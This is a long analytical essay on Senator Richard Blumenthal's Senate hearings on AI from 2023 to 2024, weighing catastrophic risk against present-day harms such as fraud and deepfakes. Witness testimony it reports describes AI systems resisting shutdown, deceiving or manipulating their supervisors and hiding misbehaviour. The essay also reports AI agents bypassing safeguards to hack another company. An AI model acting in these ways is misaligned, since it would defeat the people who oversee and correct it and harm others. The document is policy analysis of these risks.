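# Richard Blumenthal on catastrophic AI risk and present-day AI harms

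## Who Blumenthal is, and the first hearing in May 2023

Richard Blumenthal is a Democratic senator from Connecticut. In 2023 and 2024 he chaired the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, which held a series of hearings on artificial intelligence (AI). Witnesses warned of AI-assisted bioweapons and of machines that people could no longer control. Blumenthal repeated those warnings, often in the same speeches in which he talked about fraud, faked recordings, danger to children and lost jobs. His speeches raise the question of whether one senator and one set of rules can address both voice-cloning fraud and an AI system that escapes control.

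Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control, either through human misuse or its own actions. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its makers' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. This was a forecast in 2023, but by 2026 Blumenthal was demanding records from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, about AI agents that had bypassed their safeguards and hacked another firm, according to his office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026). Present-day harms are those AI already causes, such as fraud, harm to children, job losses and deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or recordings of a person made or altered with AI. Fraudsters often use voice cloning, in which AI imitates a particular person's voice.

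People who study these risks have long tended to split into camps. Will Oremus, a technology writer at The Washington Post, described the split in On the Media's *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark* (2023). Those who fear that AI will become too smart and go rogue often call their subject "AI safety", while "AI ethics" deals with tools that deceive people, or that people trust with decisions the tools are too dumb to make. Job losses don't fit neatly into either camp, because a layoff this year is a present-day harm, but the mass unemployment Blumenthal talked about in 2023 lay in the future and depended on AI much more capable than anything then on sale.

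Blumenthal had been a federal prosecutor and then, for 20 years, attorney general of Connecticut, the state's chief legal officer. His concerns about AI reflect that background in enforcement. He told the witnesses in May 2023 that Congress could create ten new agencies, but that companies would "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise. He said he could think of five regulatory failures for every success. He also recalled that about 15 years earlier he had argued for abolishing Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

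He also brought a grievance about social media. With Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, he had written the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to protect children from toxic content online. It had 31 co-sponsors by the morning of the hearing, he told NPR in Boise State Public Radio's *Congress is holding hearings on how to regulate emerging AI technology* (2023). He argued that Congress had failed to set rules while the platforms were young, and that children encountered predators and harmful content as a result. He wanted Congress to act sooner on AI. He was still making this argument in September 2024, when he feared another case of "too little too late", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a later hearing.

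The journalist Timothy B. Lee disputed this lesson in Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. He doubted that Congress could have foreseen the damage from social media 10 or 20 years earlier, and pointed out that even in 2023 nobody agreed on how to fix it. Lee thought AI was changing too fast for a major bill and suggested waiting a year or two. His objection is fair where legislators can watch a harm develop and then change their approach. It is much weaker for a danger that may be irreversible, but the social media comparison offers little help there either, because it gives Congress a reason to hurry without identifying what to prevent.

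### The hearing of 16 May 2023

The three witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer of IBM; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a critic of current AI. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a recorded statement, in an AI clone of his voice, that criticized the exploitation of personal data, the spread of disinformation and algorithmic bias. He then told the room that neither the voice nor the words were his. The voice-cloning software had been trained on his Senate floor speeches, and ChatGPT had written the text when asked how he would open the hearing. He had also asked ChatGPT why it chose those themes, and its answer cited his record on consumer protection and civil rights.

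Blumenthal said it would have been "really frightening" if the software had produced an endorsement of Ukraine's surrender or of Vladimir Putin's leadership. A little later, he listed fraud by impersonation among the harms he said people had already seen, along with deepfakes, housing discrimination and the harassment of women. Brooke Gladstone, the host of On the Media, found the demonstration "somewhat underwhelming" but granted that it made its point. Ten weeks later, in the July session that the committee published as *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024), Blumenthal said it had mesmerized and deeply frightened many people.

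A cloned voice is easy to demonstrate because the technology already exists. Catastrophic risk first came up at the hearing in a quotation, which Blumenthal misinterpreted.

Blumenthal began his questions with independent testing laboratories and "nutrition labels" for AI models, then turned to jobs. He recalled that Altman had once described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to "the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which he called his own "biggest nightmare, in the long term". He asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern about jobs.

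Altman had been writing about human extinction, not jobs. The line comes from *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which he posted on his blog in 2015, before OpenAI existed, according to *Linkpost Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, a repost on the forum LessWrong. It appears under a heading about why readers should fear machine intelligence. In the next sentence, Altman compared the threat with an engineered virus that incubates slowly and kills most of those it infects. He thought such a virus was more certain to happen, but unlikely to destroy every human in the universe the way superhuman machine intelligence might.

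At the hearing, Altman did not correct the misreading or name a nightmare. He expected a significant effect on jobs but said that nobody could predict what it would look like. He called GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, "a tool, not a creature", and said it was better at tasks than at whole jobs. He said it would entirely automate some jobs and create others that he believed would be much better, and that softening the change would fall mostly to government.

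Montgomery also answered on jobs, saying that AI would change every one of them and that IBM had pledged to train 30 million people by 2030. Marcus said that new technologies had always brought new work in the past, but he thought this one would be different in the long run, because artificial general intelligence (AGI, a loosely defined term for AI about as capable as a human across most tasks) would replace a large fraction of human jobs. He guessed that this would take 50 years. Unprompted, he added that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is", and that it was relevant to find out.

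When Blumenthal invited him to respond, Altman said his worst fears were that the field, the technology and the industry "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. He added, "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." He did not say what that would look like, and Blumenthal did not press him. Blumenthal said he hoped the rest of the industry would follow the example of OpenAI and IBM, then handed over to Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican.

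Other senators came closer to discussing catastrophic risk. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and asked what they would do about it. Altman proposed an agency that would license certain AI systems, so that companies would need government permission before developing or releasing them. He also proposed independent audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape. He told Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, that the ability to help create new biological agents would be a good threshold for such rules. He told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he wanted licensing as AI approached AGI, not for the models of 2023.

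Montgomery instead wanted what IBM calls precision regulation, which would set rules for particular uses of AI, strictest where the risk to people is greatest, and would not require a licence for the technology in general. Her approach suits a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that misleads voters, while Altman's suits a model that might help someone build a weapon. Blumenthal proposed transparency, accountability and limits on use as principles, and all three witnesses accepted them as a start. Because these principles are so broad, they cover both kinds of risk but give little guidance on how to write a law for both.

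Near the end, Marcus remarked that they had hardly talked about long-term risk. Altman agreed that they had spent most of the time on current risks and thought this appropriate, but asked that they also discuss more capable systems, which he said were "maybe not super far" away. Blumenthal replied that he had talked to Altman privately and that the increased danger from more capable AI "certainly may be closer than a lot of people appreciate". He had also asked Marcus how soon self-aware and self-learning AI might become practical. Marcus would not put a date on self-awareness and said that much greater self-improvement could come in two years or in twenty. But when Hawley raised an open letter that called for a six-month moratorium on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, Blumenthal said that he would be very worried about "a flat stop sign" because America's adversaries were moving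 ahead.

### What commentators made of the exchange

Most of those who wrote about the "nightmare" question faulted Altman's answer more than Blumenthal's premise. Lee called the second reply "still pretty vague" and noted that Altman had said earlier that year that the worst case was "lights-out for all of us". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman thinks AI will bring lots of great new jobs*, Altman dodged the question the first time and was still unspecific the second. He was more specific two weeks after the hearing, when he joined other technologists in a public warning that put the risk of extinction from AI on a par with pandemics and nuclear war, as Bove (2023) reported in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn that A.I. poses a 'risk of extinction'*.

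Marcus had pressed Altman to voice a fear that he did not share himself. He told TechCrunch that week that current AI was dangerous and a threat to democracy but would not annihilate humanity.

Oremus made the opposite complaint, that the hearing had focused on distant, speculative harms rather than what AI was already getting wrong. The transcript does not support this. Senators spent most of the session on elections, copyright, privacy, local news and liability, and both Altman and Marcus said as much before it closed. Oremus's criticism of the guest list was stronger. The subcommittee had not invited the researchers from Google's ethical AI team who had warned early about bias in large language models, and a chief executive who calls his own product dangerous and asks for regulation strikes what Oremus called "a hero pose". Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a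 research group critical of the industry, saw an irony in people professing concern while rushing out the system responsible for the harms. The institute's *The Senate is getting a crash course on how to regulate AI* repeats her remark.

Blumenthal was more trusting. He told reporters afterwards that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs", according to Lee. Marcus had also believed Altman, but came to regret it. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (2025), Marcus wrote that almost nothing discussed at the hearing had happened, and that Altman was by then resisting the regulation he had asked for.

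Blumenthal missed the warning in the sentence he quoted. "The continued existence of humanity" is a strange way to describe unemployment, and the blog post makes its meaning clear. The correction did not change how he told the story. When he announced the July hearing, he spoke of major consequences for workers, consumer privacy and society (Senator Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). In September he recalled asking Altman about his greatest fear and offering massive unemployment as his own, but he left out Altman's reply (Senator Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). He did not miss the warning altogether, though, since he has also said that greater danger may be closer than people appreciate.

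Blumenthal never said he brought up jobs to turn an abstract threat into one that voters feel, though that is a kinder reading of his remark. His own account of his constituents points the other way. He said in July that what rivets people's attention is the image of a machine out of control, self-replicating and perhaps creating pandemic viruses. Voters who already feel that threat do not need it turned into a story about jobs. The jobs remark did get press attention. A report that OODA Loop, a technology and security site, excerpted the week after the hearing counted job displacement among the senators' most emphatic concerns and quoted Blumenthal's "nightmare" as its example, with no mention of extinction.

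The likeliest explanation is that Blumenthal already planned to talk about jobs and used Altman's quotation to raise the subject. On NPR that morning he had called job losses "one of the nightmares", and in his opening statement he called the displacement of millions of workers "perhaps the biggest nightmare". The two concerns are somewhat related, since the AGI that Marcus expected to replace a large fraction of human jobs is close to the machine that Altman feared. But Blumenthal's remedy for lost jobs, skill training and relocation, would do nothing about a system that no one can switch off. By July he had read the testimony of Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio, two AI scientists who took that possibility seriously, and he now named both dangers, "not just extinction but loss of jobs".

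## July 2023: Amodei, Bengio and Russell on bioweapons and loss of control

On 25 July 2023, four days after seven leading AI companies announced voluntary safety commitments at the White House, the subcommittee met to discuss what a law should contain. Catastrophic risk, which had come up mostly in passing in May, was now a main subject. Blumenthal welcomed the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. All three witnesses had signed the same public warning about extinction as Altman. Dario Amodei ran Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, had spent a decade studying how people can keep control of machines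 more capable than themselves.

### What the witnesses warned of

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, grouped AI risks by when they would arise. Short-term risks, such as bias, loss of privacy and misinformation, already existed or soon would. Medium-term risks were two to three years off and came from people misusing AI that had become good at science and engineering. Long-term risks would grow as systems acted more on their own and became harder to control, and could come to threaten humanity as a whole. He noted that employment did not fit any one group because the effects would probably differ in each period.

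Amodei asked the senators to concentrate on the medium term, and above all on biology. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Some steps require expertise that people can't get from Google or textbooks, which helps protect the public. The models of 2023 could fill in some of those steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". He saw "a substantial risk" that models would fill in all of them within two to three years, unless developers and governments put safeguards in place.

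This forecast was an extrapolation, and he gave some of the calculation behind it. A model's power depends roughly on the number of chips that train it, multiplied by their speed and by the effectiveness of the algorithms. He wrote that the number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every year. Multiplied together, these figures imply that power grew by a factor of roughly six to twenty each year. He expected rapid change because of this growth, but the figures don't measure how much more power a model would need to master a given laboratory step. The forecast relied on the judgement of Anthropic and its experts for that.

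In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) wrote that he had once thought human-level AI was between a few decades and a century away, but now put it between a few years and a couple of decades. The early end of that range worried him most, because governments and scientists would probably need more than five years to prepare. He also explained how people could lose control of an AI system without anyone intending harm. A system given a goal could work out that being switched off would prevent it from reaching that goal, and so resist. He argued that patching the goal one exception at a time is dangerous because people tend to fix a loophole only after the system has exploited it.

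At the hearing, Bengio estimated that the right regulation could reduce the probability of a rogue AI, one that had escaped human control, "by maybe a factor of 100". He did not explain how he reached that figure or say what probability he started from. If the starting probability were one in ten, the reduction would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance, which many people would still find too high. Bengio added that bad actors would ignore the rules, so he also wanted research on defences.

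Russell's central question in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023) was how people could keep power forever over entities that would eventually become more powerful than them. The most obvious way to fail is what he called the King Midas problem, in which a system pursues a fixed objective that its makers specified badly. To achieve that objective, a capable enough system might prevent human interference, acquire resources and deceive people. Large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, added a further difficulty because they learn by imitating human writing and may absorb human goals, and nobody knows how to find out which ones.

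Russell cited social media as a present-day example of the King Midas problem. Companies trained their recommendation algorithms to maximize clicks, and in his account the algorithms learned to do so by manipulating users. He conceded that the evidence came from theory and simulations, since the companies would not let outsiders test it at scale. Bengio also saw a chatbot that insults its user, or a vision system that recognizes Black faces poorly, as a mild case of the same misalignment that could become catastrophic in a stronger system.

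Some present-day harms have the same cause as loss of control, so there is a technical reason to deal with both together. That reason doesn't apply to layoffs, or to voice-cloning fraud, where the software does exactly what the fraudster wants. Russell wrote that the elimination of jobs was of crucial importance but not directly related to the hearing's regulatory focus.

### How Blumenthal joined the risks

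Blumenthal had no such hesitation about jobs. His opening statement began with "scary", the word he kept hearing from the public, and went on to machines out of control, human extinction, and an AI that starts a nuclear response to an attack that never happened. A few minutes later he gave extinction and lost jobs as reasons for Congress to hurry, without arguing that one led to the other. His office's press release, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, listed biological threats, nuclear weapons and job losses in a single sentence, all as warnings from experts.

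After the witnesses had spoken, Blumenthal compared their warnings to a siren, then used his first question to ask about the 2024 election. He said he chose the topic because nothing focuses the attention of Congress like an election. Amodei talked about deepfakes and propaganda. Russell said that a system could write disinformation for one person, using everything that person had ever posted, and then do the same for a million people "before lunch". Bengio was worried about models that companies release for anyone to download and alter. He said someone could cheaply retrain one as an online troll, and he wanted companies to stop releasing the large ones.

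The question was about a more immediate concern than extinction, as the election was less than 16 months away. Bengio's answer led to a policy that also bears on bioweapons, and Blumenthal came back to it near the end of the hearing.

### Sexual images and nuclear bombs

Blumenthal began with the benefits of openly released models for research. As an example of abuse, he said people had made a version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, specifically to produce nonconsensual sexual material. He also mentioned a letter he and Hawley had written to Meta about LLaMA, a language model whose first version had leaked.

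Bengio replied by raising a different danger, that as models became more capable, people without much expertise could use them for bioweapons or cyberattacks. He quoted his colleague Geoffrey Hinton, who had asked whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if bombs were software. "I think the comparison is apt," Blumenthal said. He had been reading a biography of Robert Oppenheimer, and whenever he thought about AI, he thought of nuclear bombs and atomic energy.

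The comparison has some merit. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, change how it behaves and cut off anyone who abuses it. Once the company has released the model, Amodei explained, "It's entirely out of your hands." This applies both to image generators and to models that could help someone cause a pandemic.

But the case for forbidding a release depends on what people could do with the model, and the two examples differ greatly in that respect. Bengio himself said that dangerous code was "a tiny minority" of open-source software. Amodei thought the risks of the open models released so far were "relatively limited" and objected mainly to where the larger ones were heading. A law based on his distinction would stop a future model capable of helping to make a weapon, but would leave Stable Diffusion, the case Blumenthal started with, free to download.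 Keeping Stable Diffusion off the internet would have required a stricter law, which would also restrict many tools that pose no comparable danger.

Russell suggested liability instead. If a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets, he said, a warning on the packet would not excuse it when a customer built a bomb. He also wanted ways to trace a harmful output back to the model that produced it. Liability suits the sexual images well, since the victim would have someone to sue, but it is a poor defence against a pandemic, because no developer could pay for the damage and a lawsuit would come too late. Blumenthal called the issue complicated. He did not propose a ban or distinguish between the two cases.

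### The "couple of years"

Blumenthal was least accurate about when superhuman AI would arrive. "I think all of you agree we're not decades away," he said, and then, "We're perhaps just a couple of years away." He said such a system might "on its own" develop a pandemic virus, decide that Joe Biden should not be the next president, or contaminate Washington's water supply.

The witnesses had not agreed on the timing. Amodei replied that the biological risks were likely to come in two to three years and that truly autonomous models would take longer, though perhaps not much longer. Bengio said it could be a few years but "could also be a couple of decades", because nobody can predict research. Russell did not dispute the date, but his written testimony gives it little support. He doubted that more data and computing power would be enough to produce AGI, listed several breakthroughs still missing,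 and wrote that it was very difficult to predict when they would come.

Blumenthal attributed the early end of one witness's range to all three witnesses, though he qualified it with "perhaps". He had some support from Bengio, who had also written of "a significant probability that superhuman AI is just a few years away".

He also merged two dangers. Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for AI that helps a person make a weapon, but in Blumenthal's version the AI makes the virus by itself. Nine days later, in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) gave one to three years for direct threats from misuse and listed loss of control separately. The distinction matters to anyone drafting a law because screening users and blocking dangerous requests can reduce misuse but would do little about a system that acts against its own maker.

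Blumenthal's opening statement had the same problem on a smaller scale. He said that "a number of you" expected some of the most severe biological dangers in two years, and that it might be sooner. The forecast was Amodei's, and he had said two to three years. Journalists also shortened it; a Press Herald report gave Amodei's fear as "as little as two years". The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that praised the discussion of existential risk, reprinted Blumenthal's two-year line and his superhuman AI scenario in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), but not Bengio's "couple of decades".

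### What Blumenthal took from the testimony

Blumenthal followed the witnesses' proposals more closely than the dates they gave. He had decided that Congress should create an agency, and he wanted it to write rules and fund research on countermeasures against out-of-control AI. Bengio had argued for such research in his written testimony, which Blumenthal had read. Bengio's plan was more international, with several nonprofit laboratories in allied countries, partly in case one of the governments stopped being democratic. Blumenthal thought a national agency could cooperate with those laboratories.

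Russell supported the research but warned that no government agency could match the money going into AI, which he put at about $10 billion a month for AGI start-ups alone. He preferred to make companies spend their own money on it by requiring them to withdraw any system that broke the rules until they could show that it would never happen again. This would give them a strong reason to find out how their systems worked. Blumenthal liked recalls, but as a former attorney general he had seen consumers ignore them. He wanted "a cop on the AI beat" and a right for people to sue, because regulators can fall under the influence of the industries they regulate.

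Blumenthal asked about "safety brakes", a phrase of Microsoft's. The idea came from Russell's proposal that developers must be able to shut down a system and all its copies, and must do so if it starts to replicate itself. Amodei agreed that this made sense, since testers would sooner or later pass a model that turned out to be dangerous.

Blumenthal also proposed incident reporting, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's accident reports. He said that an AI company that had an "Oh, my God, how did that happen?" moment did not have to tell anyone. All three witnesses nodded, and Amodei did not think that reporting would hold back innovation. Of the measures Blumenthal raised, incident reporting most easily covers both kinds of risk, because a regulator can learn from a report without having predicted the harm.

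Blumenthal said only "I don't think it's going to happen" about a pause in AI development, and compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers. In May he had worried that America's adversaries would move ahead during a pause. Russell, who had visited China a month before the July hearing, told him that people had "slightly overstated" the threat from Chinese AI and that Chinese systems were mostly inferior copies of American ones. Amodei had written that strict safety standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome". Blumenthal did not pursue either point.

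### Amodei's scaffold

When Hawley asked each witness what Congress should do first, Amodei chose testing and auditing, which he called "a scaffolding on which we can build lots of different concerns about AI systems". He argued that each danger needs its own test, but all the tests need a law that makes companies submit their models. Once the law existed for one danger, regulators could add others, from misinformation now to biological weapons in two or three years and self-replication after that. His written list also included bias, privacy, child safety and copyright. He thought long-term risks were too abstract to legislate for directly, and that work on nearer risks would serve as practice.

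This is a better argument for Blumenthal's combination than any he made himself. The power to inspect a model during training and block its release is useful whatever risk the inspector is looking for, though expertise transfers less well from one risk to another. Blumenthal saw this, and contrasted Anthropic's use of biosecurity experts with another company that had apparently used graduate students for the same job. He asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that testers needed a high level of expertise, but thought it more important that regulators be able to replace a test once they learned it did not work.

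A test before release also misses harm that depends on what people do later, as with the altered version of Stable Diffusion. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked about fraudsters who imitate a granddaughter's voice to get money from her grandmother. Amodei pointed out that this was already illegal and favoured stronger protections. Bengio wanted penalties for "counterfeiting humans" at least as heavy as those for counterfeiting money. Neither Amodei nor Bengio suggested a test. Regulators would need a test for loss of control, but Russell wrote that nobody yet knew how to define a safety criterion that would exclude only the systems that threaten human existence. Testing before release suits bioweapons best, because experts can say fairly precisely what a model should not be able to help with.

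### The bioweapons forecast since 2023

Amodei's two-to-three-year window ran from July 2025 to July 2026. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stricter safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4, in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), and called them a precaution. Anthropic later explained that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop such weapons. That is a weaker claim than saying the model could fill in every missing step.

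By 2026 Anthropic's language was stronger. It treated its Mythos 5 model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for new ones, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It also said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. The *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the later Mythos 5.1, agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed that threshold, but objected that the finding depended too much on the subjective evaluations of a few experts. According to the broadcaster WDBO, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it could no longer give the assurance about dangerous biological research that it had given for earlier models.

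Anthropic made the forecast and also wrote most of this evidence, so independent studies matter, but their results are mixed. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with AI models to novices with only the internet. On computer-based biology problems, those with AI were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison.

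*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), however, describes a randomized trial of laboratory work with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. Overall, the group with AI did not do statistically significantly better than the group with the internet alone. It had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and the researchers' pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, but the range around that estimate included no improvement.

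One explanation is that beginners lack practical skill, which no chatbot can supply. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found another explanation, that the models had often given wrong advice. This included several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so a new trial might find a larger effect, but this is untested. Turner (2026), who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, examines in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* how far such test results are from an estimate of real-world risk.

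Amodei's warning was also conditional on nobody putting safeguards in place. Developers did add them, so the absence of an attack would not prove him wrong. The safeguards have had gaps. Anthropic's did not cover some of its contractors' traffic for 11 months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) reported in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that in September 2026 the company disclosed it had disrupted five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic did not think the cases showed an imminent threat, but it took them as evidence that researchers associated with "state actors of concern" routinely evade its controls.

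Amodei's forecast of a "substantial risk" in two to three years has held up fairly well, although no published trial has shown AI enabling a novice to complete the laboratory work. Blumenthal's suggestion that it might take less than two years has held up worse. The 2025 trial began 23 months after he spoke, and the models were still giving the novices bad advice.

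## September 2023 to 2024: one set of rules, the former insiders and the critics

On 8 September 2023, six weeks after the July hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for an AI law. Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for enforceable AI protections, according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog.

The licensing provisions of the Hawley–Blumenthal framework bear most on catastrophic risk. Under the text Senator Blumenthal's office released, companies building sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 would have to register with an independent oversight body, test their models before release and report harmful incidents. Companies whose models serve high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition, would also have to register, which extends licensing to present-day harms. The oversight body could audit applicants for either kind of risk.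 The liability provisions would let regulators and victims sue companies, mostly over harms that already happen, such as privacy breaches. Labelling rules would address deception by requiring watermarks on deepfakes and notices that a user is dealing with AI. The protections for consumers and children, which include human review of automated decisions and strict limits on generative AI for children, also address present-day harms.

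Blumenthal had called the effect on jobs his "biggest nightmare", but the text would only have the oversight body monitor and report on employment. At the July hearing, "safety brakes" had meant a way to shut down a runaway system. The text puts them under consumer protection, where the examples are notice of an automated decision and a right to human review. It does not mention biological weapons, loss of control or fraud by name.

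Groups worried about catastrophic risk welcomed some parts of the framework more than others. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* endorsed five elements, among them licensing, liability and controls on the spread of advanced AI. Labelling and the protection of children were not among the five. The Fashion Law's *As Governments Focus on AI, U.S. Senators Introduce Bipartisan Framework* reported that Daniel Colson, who ran another group concerned with AI risk, also singled out licensing, liability and limits on transfers abroad.

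Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of 2023. In September 2024 he was still telling witnesses that the text would be available "very, very shortly".

### The hearing of 17 September 2024

He said this at the subcommittee's sixth AI hearing of that Congress. He and Hawley had announced that it would explore "guardrails to protect consumers", according to a press release distributed by Publicnow (2024). The four witnesses had all worked inside or helped govern AI companies. Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's board until the upheaval of November 2023, and William Saunders had spent three years there researching how people could keep control of advanced AI. David Evan Harris had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta. Margaret Mitchell had started Google's Ethical AI team. One of Oremus's objections in May 2023 had been that the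 subcommittee left out that team's researchers, and her invitation addressed it 16 months later.

Blumenthal's opening statement, in the transcript from Tech Policy Press, began with current harms. He said Russia, China and Iran were using AI to interfere in American elections, people were making sexual deepfakes of everyone from Taylor Swift to middle-school pupils, and fraudsters were cloning the voices of relatives to take old people's savings. He called this "a preview" of a world that would keep "expanding and deepening" without enforceable rules. Then he turned to AGI, which he said offered "even more frightening prospects for harm", including that it could deceive people and have a mind of its own in cyber or nuclear war.

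The word "preview" is more convincing as a claim about Congress than about the technology. Legislators who can't stop fake phone calls are unlikely to manage anything harder. But a fraudster controls a cloned voice, whereas nobody controls the AGI that Blumenthal described, so a rise in fraud is little evidence of how likely such an AGI is.

Blumenthal was more careful about dates than in July 2023, though he still leaned towards the early end. He said the idea of AGI "in 10 or 20 years" was no longer remote, then that "one to three years" was the latest prediction before the committee. Both figures appear in *Written testimony*, where Toner (2024) wrote that many people at the leading companies thought AGI achievable within 10 or 20 years, and that some thought it could take as little as one to three. Blumenthal made the shorter estimate sound as if it had replaced the longer one, but a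 smaller group held it at the same time. Toner was reporting what insiders believed. She did not know how long there was to prepare, and she wrote that there was no agreed way to measure progress towards AGI. Her case for acting did not depend on the shortest estimate, because she thought even a decade or two called for significant preparation now.

In *Written Testimony*, Saunders (2024) thought it plausible that someone could build AGI in as little as three years. He defined AGI as systems that act on their own for long periods and do most jobs that people do. As part of his evidence, he cited an international computer science competition that he had trained for years to enter at school. OpenAI's newest system, o1, had just gone from failing to qualify for it to winning a gold medal. He warned that AGI could carry out cyberattacks by itself or help people create new biological weapons.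 He said that o1 could already help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and that a developer that rushed its tests might miss such abilities.

He also said that for long periods, he or hundreds of other engineers at OpenAI could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He said nobody knew how to keep AGI under control. Human supervisors train a model by rewarding it when it appears to do the right thing, but this stops working once a model can manipulate its supervisors or hide misbehaviour until after its release. OpenAI had set up a team to solve this problem, but the team's leaders resigned after struggling to get resources, and the team no longer existed.

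Near the end of the hearing, Saunders estimated "at least a 10% chance" of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years, though he said it would probably take longer. That three-year period ends in September 2027. By late 2026, OpenAI's agents had already hacked another company, and Anthropic could no longer give its earlier assurance about dangerous biological research.

Mitchell and Harris spoke mainly about present-day harms. Harris wanted liability for AI companies and hard-to-remove marks in AI-made content. He said lobbyists in California persuaded legislators at the last moment to change "shall" to "may", which makes a rule voluntary. Mitchell (2024), in *Written Testimony*, traced her concern to 2015, when she showed her image-captioning system photographs of a huge explosion that had wounded dozens of people. The system described the explosion as great, because its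 training data were full of cheerful captions. She wanted companies to study and document their data, which she said the industry rarely did.

Blumenthal spent more of his questions on these subjects than on AGI. He cited a survey by Thorn, a group that fights child exploitation, in which one in ten preteens and teens reported that friends or classmates had used AI to make sexual images of other children. Moments later, he said that one in ten had reported using the tools themselves. The actual finding is disturbing, but it doesn't show that one in ten made such images, since a whole class may know about one boy who did. Blumenthal could be as careless in summarizing evidence about present-day harms as in summarizing forecasts about superhuman AI.

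Although no senator asked Saunders about the stolen-model problem, he raised it again when Blumenthal asked all four witnesses whether regulation would hold back innovation. He said that if a foreign government stole a system before anyone understood its dangers, two countries could end up in a standoff, each afraid of how the other might use it.

### Distraction, and who complained of it

Many critics of the AI debate argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the people AI already hurts. Few of them discussed Blumenthal's hearings. Besides Oremus, the clearest exception is Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University who once worked under Bengio. Cho told VentureBeat in 2023 that he had read the entire transcript of the Senate session with Altman and it made him "a bit sad". He found no proposal in it for addressing immediate harms, and said that extinction was "sucking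 the air out of the room".

The transcript supports Cho's complaint no better than it supports Oremus's similar one, and even Oremus told On the Media that some of the ideas addressed short-term problems. Cho made a stronger point about military AI, which was already in use, when he said Altman had no proposal for it.

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation long concerned with threats to human survival, funded the salaries of AI fellows in Congress through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. One of the fellows worked for Blumenthal and had come directly from OpenAI. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on licensing, but said that the senator made his own decisions and put consumers ahead of industry. In Fortune's *The truth about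 how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) took the arrangement as a sign that Silicon Valley was influencing policy from inside the government.

The fellow's job history shows a possible conflict of interest, but not that he changed the framework. Altman had proposed licensing publicly, in front of Blumenthal, four months before the framework appeared, so the fellow's influence isn't needed to explain it. Horizon said it did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk or choose the offices they joined. However, an Open Philanthropy document from 2022 had said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The same question about funding applies to the 2024 hearing, because Toner had once worked for Open Philanthropy, and Politico reported that the foundation supplied almost all the funding for her research centre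 at Georgetown University. The centre said it chose its research independently.

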